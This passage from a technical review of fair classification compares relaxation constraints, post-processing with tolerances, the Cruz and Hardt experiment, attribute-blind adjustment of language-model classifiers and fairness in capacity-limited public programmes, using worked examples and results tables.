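| Dutch census, flexible | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| CelebA, linear | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
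| Communities and Crime, flexible | 2.64 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

On the Adult census data, the flexible model's relaxed gap almost disappeared, but the real gap between men and women barely changed. The linear model reached parity only by giving everyone the same prediction, which is wrong 24% of the time.

Flexible models do worse because they can change a few people's scores a lot without affecting anyone else. Suppose the average distance in a group of 100 people is 0.1 too low. Adding 5 to the distance of each of two people who were already accepted corrects the average without changing any decisions.

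Part of the failure came from how Lohaus and colleagues tuned the models. They chose the other settings, such as the penalty on complexity, for accuracy alone. When they also tuned for fairness, the relaxed methods reached small real gaps on most datasets, although the linear models still failed on CelebA. They object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the tuning produced the parity.

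Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, uses a relaxation only to push the model towards the disadvantaged group, by adding it to the training loss as a penalty with weight λ. At λ = 0 the model favours one group, and at a high enough λ it favours the other. They proved that, under mild technical conditions, the real gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The method finds that point by bisection, training a new model and measuring its real gap in each round, and ten rounds were enough in their experiments.

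With the flexible model, SearchFair cut the real gap to 0.01 on Adult and CelebA and to 0.02 on the Dutch census. On CelebA, the linear version reached a real gap of 0.02 while its relaxed gap was still 0.42, so the relaxed gap is an unreliable sign of the real one even when it is large. The guarantee does not cover accuracy, and on Adult the error rose to 24%, no better than making the same prediction for everyone.

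Other researchers have tried curves that follow the real decisions more closely than a straight line does. One earlier method sets an upper and a lower bound on the gap. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no model could satisfy both bounds unless the permitted gap was more than 1.13, even though a real gap cannot exceed 1.

Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, replace each decision with

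tanh(c × max(0, f))

where f is how far the person is above the threshold and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function. The expression is 0 for everyone below the threshold and approaches 1 above it, more steeply when c is larger. A high c makes it more faithful but harder to train with, because it is then almost flat except very close to the threshold.

For the two groups that average 0.51, the measure at c = 10 averages 0.50 for the divided group and only 0.10 for the other, so the measured gap is in the wrong direction. At c = 100 the direction is right but the gap is only 0.26, and it reaches the true 0.50 at about c = 500. Padh and colleagues found that their relaxation followed the real gap better than earlier relaxations on an artificial dataset, but a developer still has to check the real decisions.

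### Allowing a stated gap

Post-processing can constrain the real error rates directly, without a substitute. Once the model is fixed, each group's attainable pairs of false positive rate and true positive rate form the convex hull described in the credit section, and every pair in it corresponds to a rule that an organisation could use. Exact equalized odds requires all groups to share one pair, but Cruz and Hardt's linear program allows each group its own pair, as long as the pairs differ by at most r, the permitted gap.

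The program has two variables per group, the group's false positive rate and its true positive rate. It sets two kinds of condition:

- each group's pair lies inside that group's hull
- for any two groups, the false positive rates differ by at most r, and so do the true positive rates

Among the pairs that meet these conditions, it minimizes the expected loss

(harm of a false positive) × P(Y = 0) × FPR + (harm of a false negative) × P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR)

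Here FPR and TPR are the rates for the whole population, so they are weighted averages of the groups' rates. The weights are each group's share of the people with negative outcomes for FPR and positive outcomes for TPR. A hull estimated from a sample has straight edges, so every condition is linear. The loss is linear too, and standard software usually solves the program within seconds. For each group, the developer then looks up the threshold, or the mixture of two thresholds, that produces the FPR and TPR in the solution.

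For demographic parity, the program limits the difference in acceptance rates instead. With a permitted gap of 20 points in the example population, one optimal rule rejects ten of the thirty people in A who score 0.6 and accepts ten of the thirty in B who score 0.4. It accepts 60% of A and 40% of B. The 20 changed decisions lower accuracy from 70% to 68%.

| Permitted gap | Accuracy, demographic parity | Accuracy, equalized odds |
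|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| 0.10 | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| 0.20 | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| 0.33 | 69.3% | 70.0% |
| 0.40 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

While the permitted gap is smaller than the original one (0.40 for demographic parity and 0.33 for equalized odds), the best rule uses all of it, and the difference favours group A. Setting a tolerance therefore means deciding how much of the original disadvantage to leave in place. A margin of error, by contrast, would be as likely to favour one group as the other.

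A small tolerance can also remove the randomization that equalized odds usually requires. If the groups' rates are allowed to differ slightly, each group can stay on its own ROC curve, where a single threshold is enough. In one of Cruz and Hardt's illustrations, allowing a gap of 0.05 made all randomization unnecessary.

The same thing happens in the example population at a permitted gap of one thirtieth (0.033). The lender accepts people in A who score 0.8 and people in B who score 0.6 or more. The true positive rates are 0.53 and 0.50, the false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.17, and no loan depends on a lottery. Accuracy is 67.0%, slightly higher than under exact parity. Because these scores take only four values, the best rule still needs a lottery for most other permitted gaps. With finely graded scores, nearly every point on the curve has its own threshold.

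The limited size of samples is another reason to allow some gap between groups. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of a sample in which two people in one group and three in the other have the positive outcome. A rule without randomness can accept none, half or all of the two, and none, one third, two thirds or all of the three, so the rates are equal only if it accepts none of the five or all five.

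A measured gap of zero does not guarantee parity in the population, even in a large sample. Woodworth and colleagues calculated how many records are enough to tell perfect parity from a gap of a given size. For a gap of at least 10 points at 95% confidence, their formula gives about 103,000 records if the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up 10% of the population. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer records may be enough in practice.

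### Making models comparable

A model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.30 is hard to compare with one with 77% accuracy and a gap of 0.05. The second model's small gap may come from its training method, or simply from good scores and a decision rule that limits the gap. Cruz and Hardt separate these explanations with a procedure they call unprocessing. They take the scores of a model trained for fairness and find the highest accuracy those scores allow, choosing group-specific thresholds with no limit on the gap. The model can then be compared with ordinary models. Running the linear program on the same scores gives the best accuracy at any smaller gap.

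In the example population, the rank-matched scores from the law school section give equal acceptance rates and 66% accuracy at a common threshold of 0.5. If the lender instead accepts people in A from 0.4 upwards and people in B from 0.7 upwards, it makes the same decisions as the original scores produced, with 70% accuracy and a gap of 0.40. The matched scores keep all the information about who is likely to repay within each group, so only the thresholds determine the lender's combination of accuracy and parity.

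### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt's experiment combined four kinds of model with five fairness methods. The models were gradient boosting (a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression.

| Fairness method | How it works | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trains for accuracy only | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | Recodes the data before training to hide the group | 4 |
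| Correlation remover | Removes linear correlation with the group from the features | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | Repeatedly reweights the data and combines the resulting models | 4 |
| Grid search | Trains models with different penalties and chooses among them | 3 |
| FairGBM | Adds the constraint to gradient boosting | 1 |

Cruz and Hardt trained each of the 20 pairings 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models per scenario. Ten scenarios came from five tasks that used the American Community Survey, an annual census survey, to predict income, employment, public health insurance, commuting time and whether someone had recently moved. Each task had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. They ran each one once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest, black and white people. An eleventh scenario used 49,075 records from a health survey to predict heavy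 use of medical services, which brought the total to 11,000 models.

For each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on one part of the data and picked the most accurate, regardless of its equalized odds gap. They then solved the linear program for that model's scores at every permitted gap and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

In all 11 scenarios, the model made by adjusting the best scores matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM were the strongest alternatives, while the two methods that changed the data before training did poorly throughout. On the income task with four groups, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38, which left a large disparity to remove.

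Cruz and Hardt explain the result with the theorem that adjusting a nearly Bayes-optimal score is nearly optimal. Gradient boosting predicts very well from tables of this kind, and it produced the most accurate model on all five census tasks.

On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model was a gradient boosting model trained with a fairness method. The method was the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and grid search for moving house. The practical rule is therefore to adjust the best available scores, however the model was trained. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may produce better scores simply because they use much more computing time. They also cite research that found fairness constraints can help a model learn from data with wrong labels.

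The eleven scenarios also provide less evidence than they seem to. Five of them reuse the census tasks with fewer groups. Before any adjustment, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.1 on four of these five, and below 0.01 on the moving and employment tasks. The health survey results are the least certain because that dataset is by far the smallest. The strongest evidence comes from the census tasks with four groups.

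The finding applies to equalized odds on tabular data, and it assumes that the organisation knows each person's group and is allowed to use it. An organisation that can't use the group label when it makes decisions may still need a method applied during training.

### When post-processing loses information

Before this experiment, many researchers assumed that post-processing was inferior to training a fair model. Woodworth and colleagues had supported this view with constructed examples in which post-processing performs no better than guessing.

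In the main example, half the population has the positive outcome, and both group membership and one other feature predict it. Suppose group membership matches the outcome for 90% of people and the feature matches it for 80%, independently of each other given the outcome. Group A is the group in which most people have positive outcomes. The true probabilities are as follows.

| Group | Feature | Chance of a positive outcome |
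|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 97% |
| A | No | 69% |
| B | Yes | 31% |
| B | No | 3% |

The most accurate yes-or-no rule ignores the feature, accepting everyone in A and refusing everyone in B, and is right for 90% of people. A developer who has only these decisions to work with can't distinguish between people in the same group. To equalize the odds, the developer must give both groups the same random chance of acceptance, which lowers accuracy to 50%. If fairness were part of training, the model could use the feature instead. It would then satisfy equalized odds exactly, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and would be 80% accurate.

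The problem disappears if the developer has the scores. Thresholds of 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B accept exactly the people with the feature, so post-processing also reaches 80%. Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge this. Their example concerns models trained with losses that can reward only the final decision, such as the error rate or the hinge loss used in support vector machines.

Another of their examples shows that the problem can arise even when the model outputs scores. A model limited to one feature uses group membership, because that is the best single predictor. Everyone in A then scores 0.9 and everyone in B scores 0.1, and no choice of thresholds can recover the feature the model left out. After the adjustment, the squared error is 0.25, while a fair model of the same simplicity could achieve 0.16 or less.

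Woodworth and colleagues concluded from these cases that fairness has to be part of training, but they kept post-processing as a second stage. Their recommended procedure uses half the data to train a model with an approximate fairness constraint and the other half to correct the remaining gap.

Cruz and Hardt found no such failure in their scenarios, but the examples show a risk that an organisation can check for. If a model gives only yes-or-no answers, or hardly distinguishes between members of the same group, adjusting its outputs may reduce accuracy far more than retraining would.

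### Tests since 2025

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly agree with Cruz and Hardt. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) used the Adult data to compare group-specific thresholds on a logistic regression with a method trained jointly for accuracy and demographic parity. The thresholds gave a clearly better frontier, though the jointly trained method was at a disadvantage because it did not use group membership when making decisions. Its decisions still resembled group-specific thresholds, which it had reproduced from the other features. Removing the group label from a model therefore does not guarantee that it applies the same standard to everyone.

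*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested whether training and post-processing work better together than separately, as they should if they correct different problems. The tests used census income data and ENEM, a dataset from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The researchers trained a model until its gap fell below a set level, then adjusted its outputs to reduce the gap further. The combination improved results slightly in some cases but generally performed somewhere between the two methods used separately.

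Besides Adult and COMPAS, Sakata and Fukuchi tested two sets of photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. Photographs are a harder test because a neural network's scores for them may be further from the true probabilities than gradient boosting's scores for census records. The table compares the area under the trade-off curve, where larger is better, for ordinary threshold-setting (FairBayes) and for EPO and FairBiNN, which train a new model for every trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity.

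| Dataset | Group thresholds (FairBayes) | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| UTKFace | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

On UTKFace, FairBiNN's lead over thresholds is about three times the typical variation between runs. The differences on Adult and CelebA are too small to be certain with only five runs per method. Thresholds were also more dependable. FairBayes scored better than both rivals on all four datasets, including UTKFace, on a companion measure that penalizes settings that give poor combinations.

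These results do not directly contradict the 2023 experiment, because they use demographic parity as the criterion and each method starts from a different model. Without unprocessing, it is unclear whether FairBiNN did well on UTKFace because of its fairness training or because its scores were better. Sakata and Fukuchi's own method, which trains the scores to account for the thresholds applied later, raises a more serious doubt about adjusting the most accurate model. It covered a larger area than FairBayes on all four datasets, although the lead on Adult was small.

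Xian and colleagues' test on online biographies offers less guidance for text. It compared two ways of adjusting a trained model's outputs, so it does not show whether building fairness into training would have worked better.

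## Language-model classifiers: adjusting predictions when group membership is unknown

A company can now build a classifier without training a model. It describes a person to a large language model, asks a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person earns more than $50,000, and reads the probability of each answer. Many of the most capable models are closed, so customers get the outputs but not the weights or internal calculations. A customer who finds a disparity between groups therefore can't retrain the model. Asking for equal treatment in the prompt sometimes helps, but the effect depends on the wording, and if it fails, the customer can do little except try other wordings.

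Most of the post-processing methods described so far require each person's group at the moment of decision, but that group may be unknown when the input is a biography or an online comment. Attribute-blind post-processing instead estimates the probability that the person belongs to each group and adjusts the decision accordingly. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, applied this approach to language models, including a closed one.

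### Getting probabilities from a closed model

For each person in the Adult census data, the method prompts the model with three questions. The first is whether the person's income is above $50,000. The other two are what the person's sex is, first assuming that the income is above $50,000 and then assuming that it isn't. Each answer is a single letter, and the method records the probability the model gives to each letter.

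Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of a high income, an 80% chance that the person is a man if the income is high, and a 55% chance if it is low. Multiplying these probabilities gives the only four numbers the method keeps: 24% for a man with a high income, 6% for a woman with a high income, 38.5% for a man with a low income and 31.5% for a woman with a low income.

The raw probabilities can be poor, because what the model has learned about the population may not match the data and its answers can change with the phrasing of the prompt. Xian, Wan and Zhao therefore correct them with a logistic regression fitted to people whose income and sex are known. The method needs group labels only in advance and only for a sample of people.

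The interface to GPT-4o, the closed model in the study, returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers assigned a probability of nearly zero to any answer missing from that list. Where an interface returns no probabilities, a user could estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears, or by asking the model how confident it is.

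### LinearPost

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, provide the algorithm that turns such probabilities into decisions. It is called LinearPost, and it has four steps for each person:

1. Estimate each label's error risk, which is the probability that the label is wrong.
2. Estimate the probability that the person belongs to each group.
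3. Add to each label's risk a weighted sum of the group probabilities.
4. Choose the label with the lowest total.

total for a label = P(label is wrong) + sum over groups of P(group) × w(label, group)

A positive weight makes a label harder to get for people who probably belong to that group, and a negative weight makes it easier. For equalized odds, the second step estimates the probability of each combination of group and outcome, because that criterion compares people with the same outcome and nobody knows the outcome yet.

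In the example population from the opening section, the parity thresholds were 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Weights of +0.2 on accepting someone in A and −0.2 on accepting someone in B produce the same thresholds. Suppose the lender has to guess which group each of two applicants belongs to.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Probability of belonging to A | 90% | 30% |
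| Risk if accepted | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Adjustment | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.16 | 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.08 |
| Total for accepting | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Total for refusing | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Decision | Refuse | Accept |

A shared threshold of 0.5 would have reversed both decisions. Each applicant's effective threshold is a weighted average of the two group thresholds, which is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for the first applicant and 0.46 for the second.

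One in ten people like the first applicant actually belongs to B. If the lender knew which ones did, it would apply a threshold of 0.4 to them and accept them easily. Guessing their group instead leaves them worse off than no adjustment would, even though the adjustment is meant to help B.

### Where the weights come from

LinearPost finds the weights by solving a linear program for a sample of people, similar to the one with a tolerance in the census section. Here, though, nobody's group is known for certain, so a person with a 90% chance of belonging to A counts as 0.9 of a member of A and 0.1 of a member of B.

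Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. The optimal value of that variable is the rate at which the expected error would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. When group membership is known, the variable for the parity constraint is the L of the Broward County section, which was 0.1 in the example population. Dividing it by each group's share of the population, one half, gives the weight of 0.2. The weight is positive for the group that gets the label too often and negative for the other.

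By a standard theorem about duals, the best solution never gives a person a label if another label has a lower total once the weights are included. The weights are therefore enough to reproduce the solution, and they also apply to people outside the sample. If two labels tie, the weights do not determine which one to choose, so LinearPost adds a tiny random number to each risk.

### Why the group guesses must be multicalibrated

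This step needs no recorded outcomes or groups, only predictions for a sample of people. That is convenient, but it means that LinearPost equalizes the rates it calculates from its own guesses, and the real rates may differ. Xian and Zhao proved that the real gap is at most the permitted gap plus

2 × (average error in the guessed probability of a group) / (that group's share of the population)

for whichever group makes this largest. If the guesses are off by 0.02 on average and the group is 10% of the population, the real gap could be 40 points above the limit. That is a worst case, but it shows how little protection the bound gives a small group.

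Parity can hold even when guesses about individuals' group membership are inaccurate, provided the guesses are right on average among people with similar classifier scores. Suppose a predictor gives each of 100 people a 50% chance of belonging to group A rather than B, and 50 of them do belong to A. The predictor is calibrated for these people as a whole. But if 40 of the 50 with high classifier scores belong to A, and only 10 of the 50 with low scores do, LinearPost would calculate that accepting the high scorers admits 25 people from each group, when it actually admits 40 from A and 10 from B.

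Multicalibration rules this out. It requires predictions to be calibrated within many subsets of the population as well as overall. Here, each subset consists of people with the same scores and guessed group probabilities. LinearPost treats everyone in such a subset alike, so wrong guesses about individuals cancel out when it adds up acceptances. If the group predictor is multicalibrated in this sense, the real gap stays within the limit, apart from sampling error.

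Xian and Zhao approximate the condition by calibrating their predictions with standard tools on labelled data. In their tests, calibration often gave smaller gaps, higher accuracy or both, but not for every dataset and model. When they set the permitted gap very low, the actual gap no longer tracked it.

### What guessing costs

Even a perfectly multicalibrated guess at someone's group gives lower accuracy than knowing the group. Suppose the lender in the example knows which of two neighbourhoods each person lives in, but not their group. Most of A lives in one neighbourhood and most of B in the other, and neighbourhood is otherwise unrelated to repayment. The table gives the highest accuracy possible under demographic parity.

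| People whose neighbourhood matches their group | Accuracy at parity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% |
| 90% | 65.4% |
| 70% | 60.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

At 90%, the 29 people who score 0.6 in A's neighbourhood include 27 members of A and 2 of B. Refusing them closes the gap by 25 points instead of 29, so the lender has to reverse more decisions. At 70%, the lender runs out of people near the threshold and has to reverse some decisions about people who score 0.2 or 0.8. At 50%, neighbourhood doesn't help predict group membership, and the lender can do no better than accept everyone.

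In Xian and Zhao's comparison on real data, models that used known groups were generally more accurate than models that used guessed groups, but had larger gaps at first. In most cases, post-processing then left them with smaller gaps than it could reach with guesses. Xian and Zhao also constructed cases in which the original classifier is already fair but appears unfair because the group predictor is wrong, so LinearPost lowers accuracy to correct a gap that doesn't exist.

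### Results with language models

Xian, Wan and Zhao used five datasets and removed the group from the description wherever it was a separate field. The gaps below come from the most accurate classifier they built from any language model.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Training examples | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2,000 | 0.177 | 0.083 |
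| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Race, five categories | 10,000 | 0.305 | 0.315 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Black and white defendants | 2,000 | 0.220 | 0.218 |
| BiasBios | Occupation, from a biography | Sex | 20,000 | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Religions mentioned | 20,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

For CivilComments, they compared only false positive rates, because merely mentioning a religion should not make a comment more likely to be classified as toxic.

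Besides GPT-4o, they tested three models with public weights, Gemma 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They applied LinearPost to the models' probabilities, along with two methods that build fairness into the training of a small classifier. As baselines, they applied the same three methods to the open models' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model, and to the original columns of the tabular datasets. Another baseline had no fairness correction.

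They report the results as trade-off curves and give no table of accuracy before and after adjustment. They also summarize each curve by the area between it and the accuracy of always predicting the most common label, giving more weight to small gaps. The fairness methods generally gave better curves than the uncorrected baseline for both GPT-4o and the open models, and more capable models tended to do better.

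The probabilities from the prompts also worked better than the embeddings, even though embeddings contain far more information. On Adult, each person has four probabilities but 4,096 embedding values in the smaller Llama model, and 2,000 training examples are too few to fit that many. The probabilities were best with fewer than 1,000 examples, so they are most useful to an organisation with few labelled records. The original columns were best with somewhat more examples, and the embeddings were best with the most.

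*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) gives a similar warning with before-and-after figures. It compares a language-model method with an ordinary trained model and with COT, a conventional fairness method. Each cell shows accuracy and the demographic parity gap between the sexes.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | COT | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.9%, 0.18 | 84.5%, 0.13 | 77.1%, 0.15 |
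| COMPAS | 64.6%, 0.28 | 65.1%, 0.06 | 59.6%, 0.07 |
| Credit | 81.3%, 0.02 | 81.2%, 0.01 | 62.8%, 0.03 |

COT was more accurate than the language model and had a smaller gap on all three datasets, including COMPAS, where the language model's gap was small.

Xian, Wan and Zhao also tested leaving out the group questions. This made the results worse in nearly all cases, with exceptions on three datasets. On COMPAS, the questions added little because the model was bad at guessing race. Even after correction, its guesses had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy in each group) of 66%, where chance is 50%. On the biographies, the probabilities of the 28 occupations already predicted a person's sex with 88% balanced accuracy, and asking directly raised this to 99.6%.

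### Flipping the most biased decisions

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from the original decisions and ask which ones to reverse. For demographic parity, they give each person a bias score:

bias score = (how far reversing the decision closes the gap) / (how much accuracy the reversal loses)

For an accepted person, the numerator is P(A)/π(A) − P(B)/π(B), where A is the favoured group, P(A) is the probability that the person belongs to group A, π(A) is that group's share of the population, and P(B) and π(B) are the same quantities for group B. For a refused person, the numerator has the opposite sign. The denominator is twice the probability that the decision is correct, minus 1.

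The first applicant above has a numerator of 0.9/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.6 and a denominator of 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10, so the bias score is 16. The second applicant's score is 0.8 / 0.06 = 13.3. The weights used earlier correspond to reversing every decision with a bias score above 10, so both methods reverse both decisions. An applicant who scores 0.55 but has only a 70% chance of belonging to A has a bias score of 8 and keeps the loan.

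Equal opportunity also needs only one bias score. Equalized odds needs two, one for each outcome, and the method reverses decisions that fall on one side of a straight line when the two scores are plotted against each other. Decisions therefore don't change in a fixed order as the limit tightens. In one simulation, tightening the limit from 0.15 to 0.01 restored some decisions that the looser limit had reversed.

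Chen and colleagues choose the cut-off or line on a validation set, a separate sample in which everyone's group is known. They measure the actual gap in that sample, whereas LinearPost uses predicted group membership. In their method, a poor group predictor therefore mainly lowers accuracy, and the bound on the excess gap depends only on the sample's size.

They tested the method on CelebA, the celebrity photograph dataset, by predicting how people labelled each face. Each cell shows accuracy and the equalized odds gap on test data. The last column shows results for the 2016 method of Hardt and colleagues, which uses the recorded group.

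| Predicted label and group | Unadjusted | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of 0.01 | Hardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, by sex | 81.9%, 0.24 | 80.1%, 0.02 | 79.3%, 0.04 | 71.7%, 0.04 |
| Big nose, by sex | 84.1%, 0.45 | 83.3%, 0.04 | 83.2%, 0.02 | 78.2%, 0.01 |
| Bags under eyes, by age | 85.6%, 0.14 | 85.1%, 0.05 | 83.6%, 0.02 | 81.7%, 0.02 |

In the second row, a large gap almost disappeared while accuracy fell by less than one point. The method in the last column aimed for exact parity, and its large losses suggest that it worked from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, so they are not evidence that knowing the group is a disadvantage.

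On COMPAS, bias scores did worse than the rank-matching of Jiang and colleagues, which knows each defendant's race. The validation set had only 1,056 people, and the gaps on test data were well above the limits. (A Canadian college has since tried bias-score flipping in practice, as a later section describes.)

### Tests with noisy group guesses

Chen and colleagues also added random errors to the predicted probabilities of both outcome and group on Adult and CelebA. Even at the highest setting, where errors ranged from −0.1 to 0.2, the gap stayed near or below its limit, and accuracy mostly fell by less than one point. In another test, they weakened the model that recognised sex in photographs, which did not noticeably harm accuracy or parity. But the weakened model was still right about 95% of the time, so the test shows little about guesses as poor as the language models' guesses of race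 on COMPAS.

In a third test, they replaced the trained group predictor with CLIP, a general-purpose model that measures how well a caption fits an image. They compared each photograph with four captions, such as "a photo of Attractive Male", and converted the scores into probabilities. With a limit of 0.05, this reduced the gap from 0.24 to 0.01 and accuracy from 81.6% to 79.9%. With a limit of 0.01, the gap on test data was 0.05. An off-the-shelf model can supply useful guesses, but a very tight limit is unlikely to hold on new data.

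### Asking the model twice

Counterfactual averaging, the method in *CAFP*, avoids guessing a person's group. It applies to models that take the group as an input. The user runs the model once with each of the two possible groups, keeping all other inputs the same, and averages the two scores. If an applicant scores 0.60 as a man and 0.50 as a woman, the new score is 0.55 whatever the applicant's sex.

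Each cell of the table shows gradient boosting's accuracy and demographic parity gap. The groups are based on sex in Adult, race in COMPAS and age in German credit.

| Dataset | Unadjusted | Counterfactual averaging | Equalized odds, known group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.9%, 0.18 | 86.8%, 0.16 | 84.4%, 0.11 |
| COMPAS | 66.2%, 0.18 | 65.6%, 0.14 | 62.4%, 0.04 |
| German credit | 74.8%, 0.07 | 74.9%, 0.04 | 72.9%, 0.03 |

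Averaging barely reduced accuracy, but most of the gap remained on the two larger datasets. It removes only the direct effect of the group input, and other features can still act as proxies for group membership. The much larger fall for a logistic regression on Adult, from 0.187 to 0.116, is doubtful. The gap was 0.187 with each person's recorded sex and 0.178 with the sexes swapped, so averaging the two scores should normally give a gap between those figures.

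*CAFP* also states a theorem that the remaining equalized odds gap is at most half the average change in score when the group is switched. This can't be right for a model that ignores the group. In the example population, the scores don't depend on the group label, so the bound is zero, but a common threshold of 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.33.

For the same reason, counterfactual averaging would have no effect on a language model whose prompt leaves out the person's group. If the prompt includes the group, the method is easy to apply but requires a second query.

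### Group treatment by another route

One objection to LinearPost and bias scores is that predicting someone's race or sex in order to adjust for it still treats people by group. This objection has mathematical support, since Chen and colleagues show that when the features fully determine a person's group, their rule for equal opportunity becomes a separate threshold for each group. An attribute-blind rule comes very close to that when it is applied to biographies that reveal sex 99.6% of the time.

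An attribute-blind rule does give two people with identical features the same chance of acceptance, while group-specific thresholds may accept one and refuse the other. But this doesn't help the first applicant. If the 90% guess came from a neighbourhood, the lender refused the loan because of an address that indicates group membership but has no bearing on repayment. Such guesses are most likely to harm people who are unlike most of their group.

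Privacy is also a weak argument for estimating people's groups. Chen and colleagues recommend their method for cases where privacy rules keep the group hidden, but the method estimates it for everyone, including people who chose not to disclose it. Most of these objections don't apply to counterfactual averaging, because it never estimates anyone's group, but it also narrows the gap the least. The section on US employment tests covers whether the law treats a guessed group differently from a recorded one. An organisation that can ask people for their group and lawfully use the answer has little reason to guess.

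## Public programmes with few places: when parity costs almost no accuracy

Many public programmes can help only a fixed number of people. They rank everyone by score and work down the list until the places run out. Parity then means moving places from one group to another, and the loss in accuracy is any resulting drop in the number of people in need whom the programme reaches. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani measured this loss in four settings and found almost none.

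### Four programmes

| Programme | Predicted outcome | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Dropout prevention, San Salvador | Student does not return next year | 10,000 | 25% | Students too old for their grade, and others |
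| Help for school crowdfunding projects, United States | Project misses its funding goal | 1,000 | 24% | Poorer and less poor schools |

The first three came from work with government agencies, whose budgets set the number of places. The fourth is a hypothetical programme built on public data from the charity DonorsChoose.

The positive outcome here is the problem the programme looks for, and the positive decision is a place on the list. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of people on the list who had the predicted outcome. When the list's length is fixed, precision also determines the overall true positive rate and accuracy, so the same list is best on all three. They chose equal opportunity as their parity criterion because the main harm in an assistance programme is missing people who need help.

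All the unadjusted models had unequal true positive rates across groups. In Johnson County the rate was about 50% higher for white residents than for others, and in San Salvador the disparity reached 250%. These are ratios, which can be large even when the gap in percentage points is small. San Salvador has about 300,000 students a year, so at a 25% dropout rate, 10,000 places can cover at most 13% of those who drop out, which keeps the overall true positive rate low.

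### Dividing the places

The adjustment gives each group its own threshold while keeping the total number of places fixed:

1. Rank the members of each group by score.
2. For each person, calculate the share of their group's positive cases found at that rank or above.
3. Merge the groups into one list, ordered by that share, with the smallest first.
4. Fill the places from the top and count how many go to each group.

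Apart from ties, only one division of the places among the groups fills them all and equalizes the true positive rates. Step 2 requires known outcomes, so Rodolfa and colleagues worked out the division on an earlier cohort. They then retrained the models, gave each group the number of places from that division in a later cohort, and measured the results there.

In a first test on Johnson County data, the adjustment lowered precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models tested, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. Across the four programmes, it never changed precision by more than one point, or five people on a list of 500. In Johnson County, white residents' true positive rate had been 40% to 100% higher than Black residents', and the adjustment brought the ratio of the two rates close to one.

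The changes in precision were small, and none was statistically significant. The lack of significance alone would be weak evidence that precision barely changed, because each programme had only five to ten test cohorts.

More complicated methods did no better. Choosing the best model for each group separately did not raise precision, and it left larger disparities for Hispanic residents, who made up only about 11% of each cohort. Training with a fairness constraint of the kind Zafar and colleagues use left the 500 highest scorers as unequal as those of an ordinary model, because such a constraint equalizes rates at the model's own threshold and a short list uses a much higher one. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in several standard methods on the Adult census data, where the demographic parity gap varied widely with the number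 of people selected.

### Why a short list can make parity cheap

Giving a place to someone in group B instead of someone in group A loses, on average, the difference between their scores. The total cost is therefore

loss of precision = (number of exchanges × average difference in score) / (number of places)

If many people near the cut-off have almost the same score, the difference is close to zero and the exchanges lose almost no accuracy. This is likely when each group has more high scorers than the programme has places for that group.

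The example population from the opening section shows the effect. Suppose the positive outcome is now a need for help, and the programme equalizes the true positive rates of the two groups.

| Places | True positive rates before (A, B) | Precision before | Precision after | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11, 0.04 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 25 | 0.27, 0.10 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
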